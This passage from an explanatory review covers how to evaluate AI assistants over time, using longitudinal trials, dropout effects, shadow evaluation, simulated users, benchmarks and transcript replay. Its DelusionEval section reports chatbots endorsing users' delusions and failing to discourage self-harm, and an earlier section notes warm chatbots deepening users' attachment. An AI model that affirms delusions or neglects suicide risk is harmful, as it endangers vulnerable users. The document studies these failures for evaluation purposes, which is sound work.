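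The logs show that participants ignored 8% of suggestions in the first session and between 13% and 18% in the next three, so they stayed more selective even after their trust ratings had recovered. They also worked faster. Some watched each recording twice in the early sessions, but nobody did by the fourth. From the third session, some watched with hardly a pause and dealt with suggestions as they appeared, which could reflect either skill or carelessness.

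A single session would also have missed the difference between the assistants, because participants rated the assistants' expertise almost equally at first and told them apart only from the second session onward.

The study was small, and under its plan all participants appear to have received the same set of recordings in each session. The dip might therefore partly reflect the assistants doing badly on the second set. A future study could rule this out by giving participants the sets in different orders.

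A much larger trial found a slower change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activations of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to make five fixed versions, from cold and formal to warm and companionable. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished.

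In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the warm versions slightly less engaging than at first and the cold ones more engaging. A provider that chose between them after one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. The warm versions were never significantly more helpful, and they had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

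Attachment, by contrast, increased. The sadness people reported when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily access, so the end of the study may have caused part of it. About 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that would not show in an average across all participants.

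### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Kirk and colleagues controlled the AI's style. A trial by researchers at OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also raised the question of how the amount of use matters. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). Participants rated their mood before and after each session and completed longer questionnaires every week, while the system logged their messages.

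Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and individual averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28. The table shows differences in final scores, adjusted for each person's earlier score. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. The last row gives the difference for each additional standard deviation of daily use.

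| Comparison | Loneliness | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, against text | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice, against text | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics, against free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 |

These differences are all statistically significant but small. The standard deviation of loneliness between people at the start was 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 is about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

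The results in the first three rows come from random assignment, but Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot. The voices themselves increased that time (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, against 4.4 with text), so the adjustment removes part of their effect. When the team let the effect of each voice vary with daily use, the voices' advantages faded for heavy users.

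The last row shows only a correlation, because people chose how much to talk beyond the required minimum. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. To test whether use affects loneliness, researchers could randomly assign people to talk for 5 or 20 minutes a day, then compare the groups by assigned time, even if some people didn't follow it.

Participants as a whole ended the trial slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since every group used a chatbot and there was no group without one for comparison. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so the trial cannot show how it changed during that week.

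Other trials have added the missing comparison group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use the companion app Replika or do a daily task without AI. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed students at several universities for six weeks. Sense of belonging improved among students using Flourish, a wellbeing app, and stayed relatively flat in the control group. By contrast, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the company that makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, measured only how its users changed over their first four weeks in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*. Like the 70 and the 66, these results have no comparison group, and people who look for help at a bad moment often improve anyway.

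Using a system can also change the preferences behind people's ratings. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that, in a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same nine-group design, emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it.

### Who is left at the end?

Dropout can raise average scores in a way that looks like learning. Suppose 100 administrators rate the assistant at 70 on average, and the 25 least satisfied, who average 46, stop using it. The remaining 75 average 78, so the company sees a gain of 8 points although nobody has changed their mind. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing the remaining users' scores with their own earlier scores, and by reporting how many people left each group.

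When studies compare long-standing users with newcomers, dropout can also look like learning. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful responses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the gap was about 4 percentage points after adjusting for the task, the model, the type of use and the country. Practice is a plausible reason, but people who got poor answers early on may also have stopped using Claude, leaving a more successful group behind.

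The Flourish trial limited the problem by including everyone in the analysis, however little they had used the app. This keeps the groups comparable, but it measures the effect of an organisation offering people the app rather than the effect of using it.

Some people drop out before a study begins. In February 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) reported that its new experiment on how much AI speeds up programmers gave unreliable results, mainly because more developers had declined to take part rather than work without AI. METR thinks this made the measured speed-up too small. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who volunteered.

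Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Developers returning from METR's earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, compared with an estimated 4% less for new recruits. This gap does not establish a benefit of experience, because both estimates are compatible with no speed-up and the two groups also differed in other ways.

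### Two versions, the same requests

Keeping some users on an old version for comparison denies them the benefits of the update. Suppose an update saves each of 1,000 users 10 minutes a week. Holding half of them back for 12 weeks would lose them 1,000 hours in total. Holding back only 50 would reduce the loss to 100 hours but make the comparison's margin of error about 2.3 times as wide. If the old version has a dangerous fault, keeping anyone on it may be wrong, however useful the comparison.

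Outside evaluators also depend on the provider, and the notice periods that Facchini found are too short to protect a year-long study. Running an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did, avoids this dependence, but the results then apply to a model that most people don't use.

Replaying saved requests on different versions of a system avoids having to keep some users on an old version. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to OpenAI's older image generator, DALL-E 2, or its newer one, DALL-E 3, and asked them to reproduce a picture in at least ten attempts. The main analysis covers 1,893 people, including a third group whose prompts another model rewrote. The researchers later ran the prompts written for each generator on both generators. They did all these runs at the same time so that drift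 could not affect the comparison, and averaged ten images per prompt to reduce random variation.

The table shows the gain in similarity to the target picture over the old prompts on the old model.

| Prompts written for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

The better model accounts for about half of the total gain. The other half came from people adapting to it, mostly by writing longer and more detailed prompts. Replaying only the old prompts would have missed that half. The new prompts seem to have helped only on the new model, which would be an interaction like the administrators'. However, the difference between the two prompt effects (0.0080 and 0.0020) needs its own significance test.

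The method suits single requests whose results someone other than the user can judge. In a conversation, the user's next message depends on the last reply, so a saved message may make no sense after a different reply.

Companies can make a similar comparison while people are working. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among researchers who run experiments at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Netflix. In a *shadow evaluation*, the current model and its proposed replacement answer the same live requests, but users see only the current model's reply. The company can then compare the quality, safety and computing cost of the two replies without giving users answers from an untested model.

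The company could run this test separately on requests from new and experienced administrators. If the new model did worse mainly on the experienced administrators' requests, their habits would be a likely cause. The test cannot show how people would react to the new answers, because users never see them. If the model is an agent that takes actions, the shadow copy must also run in a sandbox, or it might delete a table that the user wanted to keep.

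Chou and colleagues add that people may change what they use a product for. A two-week test of a coding agent might cover routine debugging, while people later use the agent to move whole programs to a new system. If the test included no such work, even a huge amount of debugging data could not make up for its absence. Some users put off by an early failure might also never return to try the improved model. The group therefore sees a role for long-term *holdbacks*, in which some users don't receive a change for an extended period, and for recording the model version with every result. They disagreed about whether AI products need new evaluation methods.

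### Can a formula do the separating?

*UX in the Age of AI* proposes three statistics, together called ADUX-Stat, for systems whose behaviour varies. The paper acknowledges that it has not tested them with real users. Its results come from applying them to five kinds of product, using earlier studies and simulated samples.

The Interaction Entropy Index measures how widely users' ratings are spread:

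Entropy = −Σ *p*(*r*) log₂ *p*(*r*)

Here *p*(*r*) is the share of ratings equal to *r*. If everyone gives a 4, the entropy is 0 bits. It is 1 bit whether the ratings split evenly between 4 and 5 or between 1 and 5, because entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the ratings are. The paper treats high entropy as a sign that users find the system unpredictable, but a perfectly consistent assistant that half its users love and half hate would also score 1 bit. Having the same people rate repeated sessions would help distinguish an unpredictable system from one that users disagree about.

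The Bayesian Usability Confidence Score gives a range for the task completion rate. It starts from a prior distribution, Beta(*α*₀, *β*₀), which expresses what the evaluator believed beforehand. After *n* completions in *N* attempts, the distribution becomes

Beta(*α*₀ + *n*, *β*₀ + *N* − *n*)

With the neutral prior Beta(1, 1) and 8 completions in 10 attempts, the most plausible 95% of values for the completion rate run from about 52% to 96%. This range is too wide to justify reporting only "80%" after a small test. The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which may not be true after an update. If 8 of 10 people succeed before an update and 2 of 10 after it, the range calculated from all 20 results is about 30% to 70%, which excludes both observed rates. The paper also suggests basing the prior on past data, but after an update those data describe a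 different product.

The Temporal Drift Coefficient is meant to track change. It is the slope *β*₁ of a straight line through the average usability scores *U*(*t*) from at least five points in time:

*U*(*t*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *ε*(*t*)

If practice adds *L* points a month to users' scores and changes to the system add *S*, the slope of scores over time estimates only the sum, *L* + *S*. A slope of +2 could come entirely from users learning or entirely from the system improving. It could also mean that users gain 4 points a month from practice while the provider's updates take away 2, so scores rise even though the system is getting worse.

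A straight line fitted to the ratings can also miss a temporary dip. Ratings of 4.5, 3.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5, a pattern like the one Kuang and colleagues found, give a slope of +0.1, which looks like a slight, steady improvement.

The slope is more informative when the evaluator calculates it separately for each group. It mainly reflects practice for people who stay on a pinned version, and changes to the system when a new group of users tries the current version at each wave. If the slope for regular users of the current version is well below the sum of those two slopes, the updates are probably undoing some of what those users have learned.

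## Can simulated users and benchmarks replace studies with people?

Evaluators who cannot follow groups of people for months after every update have four main substitutes.

| Substitute | What the evaluator puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set (benchmark) | Questions with known answers | The share the model gets right |
| Simulated users | A goal and a description of a person, for a second language model to act out | Whole conversations, a success rate and sometimes ratings |
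| Transcript replay | Excerpts from real conversations with an earlier system | The new model's reply at each point, with a score |
| Inspection assisted by AI | Screens, a task and a set of questions or rules | A list of likely problems |

An evaluator can run any of these overnight, but the results may not predict what happens to people. Researchers have studied this most closely for simulated users.

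### Digital twins go shopping

*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) asked 40 people in the US to shop with Rufus, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. Each person did two tasks, such as finding a monitor for up to $400 and an outfit for a summer wedding, and described their background, shopping habits and personality in a long questionnaire. The researchers then gave each person's profile to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which repeated the two tasks in a web browser and filled in the same survey. They call these simulated shoppers "digital twins".

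| Average per session | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation turns | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Total length of messages, in characters | 120 | 218 |
| Satisfaction with the chosen product (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The twins and their humans did not differ significantly in the number of turns or in their ratings of trust, helpfulness, enjoyment and coherence. But the twins looked at more products, and the order of their actions had little in common with their humans' (a similarity of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). A twin picked the same product as its human in one session in 80 (1.3%). That figure needs a baseline, because the same person might well choose a different monitor a week later.

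Two of the matches are weaker than they look. Sun and colleagues report a score of 0.9 out of 1 for agreement on whether to buy, but every human participant bought something, so a program that always bought would have scored 1. Similar average ratings do not show that any twin rated Rufus as its human did. The twins also had an advantage, because their profiles drew partly on people's behaviour in the same sessions the twins were meant to reproduce.

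The participants and the twins differed most in their written comments. One participant complained that Rufus had got her gender wrong and shown her men's clothing, and others missed having the wider choice of an ordinary search. The twins praised the assistant's organisation and hardly mentioned bad experiences. Usability tests exist largely to collect such complaints, so Sun and colleagues are right to treat the twins' judgements as a rough signal for early testing.

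### Customers who are too easy to serve

A larger comparison used τ-bench, a common test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop while a language model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 tasks, then compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

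The transcripts suggest that this is because simulated customers write differently from people. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o as the customer, and polite messages in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. A person typically begins by asking for help with a return, whereas a simulated customer may give a name, email address, order number and date in the first message, so the agent never has to ask for them. Simulated customers also complained less when something went wrong. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) adds that the simulated customer in τ-bench cannot give up its goal, although giving up is one of the first things a usability test records.

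Using a stronger model does not reliably make simulated users more realistic. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 and GPT-5 scored 72.4, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial, Zhou, Sun and colleagues added their findings about real customers to a simulator's instructions. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

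Simulated ratings also differed from people's ratings. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, but rated task success slightly lower. Participants thought that 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark's automatic scoring marked as failures had succeeded. They may have been wrong, since a customer cannot see whether the agent changed the correct record in the database.

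The 451 people were also role-playing, with assigned goals and no money at stake, so they had less reason to lose their temper than real customers would. The true gap may therefore be wider.

Simulations can also match some people better than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of the shop tasks with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent. They had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it completed in all five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, which the simulation overestimated by more than 10 points.

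An accurate average can also hide errors that cancel out. Across all US participants, the agent succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, compared with 0% in simulation, and on 39.0% at a middle level of difficulty, compared with 60% in simulation. Chance explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so selecting tasks that the agent failed in all five simulated runs makes the simulated success rate too low.

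When only the model playing the customer was changed, the agent's success rate on the full set of 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A provider that upgraded its simulator and its agent together could therefore mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

### Can a simulated user be fooled like a person?

Success rates are among the easier things to simulate. Language models are less suited to showing whether users would catch an error or give in to pressure. For example, a model playing a novice database administrator has been trained on text about which commands delete data, so it may catch an error that a real novice would miss.

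*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how language models and people respond to persuasion, using online debates in which the original posters had said whether a reply changed their view. When judging the same replies, the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. They were also harder to persuade when asked to judge as an observer instead of playing the poster.

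*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that an unskilled persuader swayed a plain simulated target too easily, but not a target with an explicit model of its own beliefs. The choice of target also changed which of several leading models looked most persuasive. Testing for undue influence with simulated users could therefore lead evaluators to approve the wrong product.

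In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing quality scores for user simulators fall when the simulated users are faulty. They started from real sessions in which people and agents had built things such as web apps and games. They then gave simulated users one of ten faults, such as approving broken work, stopping too early, pursuing a different goal or favouring one agent.

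Four earlier sets of scores detected six, six, five and none of the ten faults, and none of the four detected the favouritism. One set, VISTA, almost always ranked a group of simulated users who approved broken work above a group who did not, even on its best measure for that fault. A simulated user can therefore score highly for realism even if it accepts anything.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' new scores caught all ten faults. This is limited evidence for the scores, because the researchers designed them and the faults within the same framework, and counted a fault as caught if any one score reliably fell on average. The scores were much worse at separating individual faulty sessions from sound ones. For faults in a user's goal, requirements or manner, a cut-off that accepted 5% of the faulty sessions accepted only 10% of the sound ones. One fault, stopping too early, made the simulated users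 look more realistic as a group, because without it they went on for longer than real users do.

None of the six simulators tested came first on all three levels: ranking agents correctly, behaving like real users as a group, and staying true to the individual user. Evaluators therefore have to choose a simulator for a particular purpose. If a simulator ranks agents correctly, that does not show that its complaints about them are credible.

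### When the model does well alone

Fixed question sets leave out the user. HALIE, a framework that Stanford researchers introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to include people in the evaluation. Participants worked with language models on tasks such as crosswords and question answering, and the researchers assessed the process and the users' experience as well as the final output. They found that the models that performed better on their own did not always perform better when people used them.

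HALIE needed new participants for every model. Many later frameworks kept the conversation but simulated the user, which made them repeatable but meant that the simulation had to be checked. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes one such check, SimulatorArena, which compares ratings from simulated conversations with human ratings. It also describes work by Naous and colleagues, who used real users' messages to train models to simulate users and found that the assistant appeared to perform worse with these more realistic users.

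A trial of medical advice by Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford shows that the gap between a model and its users can be large. Almost 1,300 people received scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. They had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, for example see a doctor or go to hospital. Some used GPT-4o, Command R+ or Llama 3, while a control group used any other method, usually a search engine. The figures come from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

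| | Right condition | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 95% | Over 56% |
| People with a model | Under 35% | About 44% |
| People with a search engine | Over 40% | – |

People who used the models were worse at naming the condition than people who searched the web, and their decisions about what to do were no better than the control group's. Someone who had seen only the 95% figure would have expected the models to help a great deal.

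The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives three reasons. People often did not know what information the model needed, small differences in wording produced very different answers, and the answers mixed good advice with bad. Two participants described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding in the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote that they suddenly had the worst headache ever, and the model correctly urged immediate care. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the model advised them to lie down in a dark room.

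The fall from 95% to under 35% thus occurs partly because people leave out details the model needs and partly because they don't use the correct answers it gives. An evaluator can separate these causes by checking whether the right condition appeared anywhere in the model's replies. If it rarely did, the model should ask more questions. If it usually did, people are overlooking or rejecting good advice, and the answers need to be clearer. The same check would work for the database administrator. A benchmark question about a slow query includes the table structure and the query, whereas she may only type that the reports page has been slow since Tuesday.

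Those three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the information they need from users. The evidence on newer models is mixed and comes from other kinds of study. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real conversations in four Global South countries and found that the rate of high-risk responses rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. However, the models were not randomly assigned, so people may have asked the later ones riskier questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that beginners found models useful for step-by-step instructions but struggled to get accurate answers on a more specialised task.

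Other people gain a lot from using a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, students gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a model and 32.4% without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to mention. A benchmark score cannot show whether a product's users will resemble the students or the public.

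### Replaying real conversations

Tests that replay transcripts at least use messages from real people. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from the chat logs of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. The researchers removed names and other identifying details, then extracted 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each.

The new model receives the first user message and replies. A second model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The new model then receives the conversation up to the second user message, with the original chatbot's reply in place of its own, and answers again. An excerpt with ten user messages gives ten tests.

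GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour in 50.3% of its replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. Newer and larger models were not always better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%). Adding 350 earlier messages to the history increased the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts, from 30.0% to 41.1%.

The percentages are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often ordinary users encounter such behaviour. The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any rerun would look like an improvement. In the original logs, 86.2% of replies were delusional, and GPT-4o wrote most of them. The scoring model also agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

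As with any saved conversation, the main limitation is that the replay cannot show how the user would have responded to a different reply. Suppose a man writes that number plates are sending him messages. The original chatbot agreed, but the new one says that he sounds exhausted and suggests calling his sister. The replay discards this reply and continues with the old chatbot's agreement and the man's delighted response. He might have called his sister, argued, or opened a different chatbot, but the test cannot show which.

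The new model also has to continue a conversation in which it seems to have already endorsed the delusion, which it might never have done by itself. This makes replay a good test of whether a model can recover after endorsing a delusion, but a poorer test of whether it would endorse one in the first place. A simulated user could answer the new reply, but would be too cooperative, as in τ-bench. Recruiting people in a delusional state to test chatbots would be indefensible, so replay may be the best available test for this kind of harm before release.

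### Inspection by a machine that rarely gets lost

AI can also assist with inspection. In a *cognitive walkthrough*, an inspector goes through a task screen by screen and asks whether a new user would know what to do next. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) found that language models took different routes from people and picked the right path more often, so they can miss the places where people get lost. The researchers therefore tried asking the models separately how confusing each screen was. An evaluator can use such ratings to decide which screens to test with people first, but not to estimate how many users will get stuck.

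### Checking a large simulation with a small study

The substitutes suit different questions:

| Substitute | Can help to answer | Still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed question set | Does the model know the answer when it has all the facts? | Do users supply the facts and act on the answer? |
| Simulated users | Which versions break down in long tasks, and which deserve a human test? | How many users succeed, give up or accept errors? |
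| Transcript replay | How does a new model answer messages that real people sent? | What would they have done next? |
| Inspection assisted by AI | Which screens break a rule or look confusing? | How often does this stop anyone? |

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. The evaluator should report whether the ranking and main conclusions still hold with people. The participants should include groups a simulator is likely to represent badly, such as speakers of African American Vernacular English in the study by Seshadri and colleagues.

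If the smaller set is a random sample of the tasks, it can also correct the simulated success rate:

Corrected rate = simulated rate on all tasks + (human rate − simulated rate on the tasks people also did)

Suppose simulated users succeed in 78% of 1,000 tasks. In a random sample of 100 of these tasks, people succeed in 62 and simulated users in 76. The corrected estimate of people's success rate across all 1,000 tasks is 78% + (62% − 76%), or 64%.

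The simulation adds more when simulated users and people succeed on the same tasks. Suppose that only the simulated user succeeds in 21 of the 100 tasks, and only the person does in 7. The corrected rate then has a margin of error of about 10 points, slightly worse than the 9.5 points from the 100 people alone, so the other 900 simulated sessions did not improve the estimate. If the counts are 15 and 1 instead, the margin shrinks to about 7.6 points, as good as a study with 157 people, so the simulation has saved the evaluator 57 sessions with people.

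The correction may not hold for the next version. Suppose an update makes the assistant demand an order number before it will help. Simulated customers, who have the number ready, might now succeed in 84% of tasks, while many real customers search their email for the number or close the window. Subtracting the old gap of 14 points would wrongly suggest that people's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. An evaluator can reuse an old correction for a change that users never see, such as a faster database, but needs new human sessions when an update changes what the assistant says or asks for.
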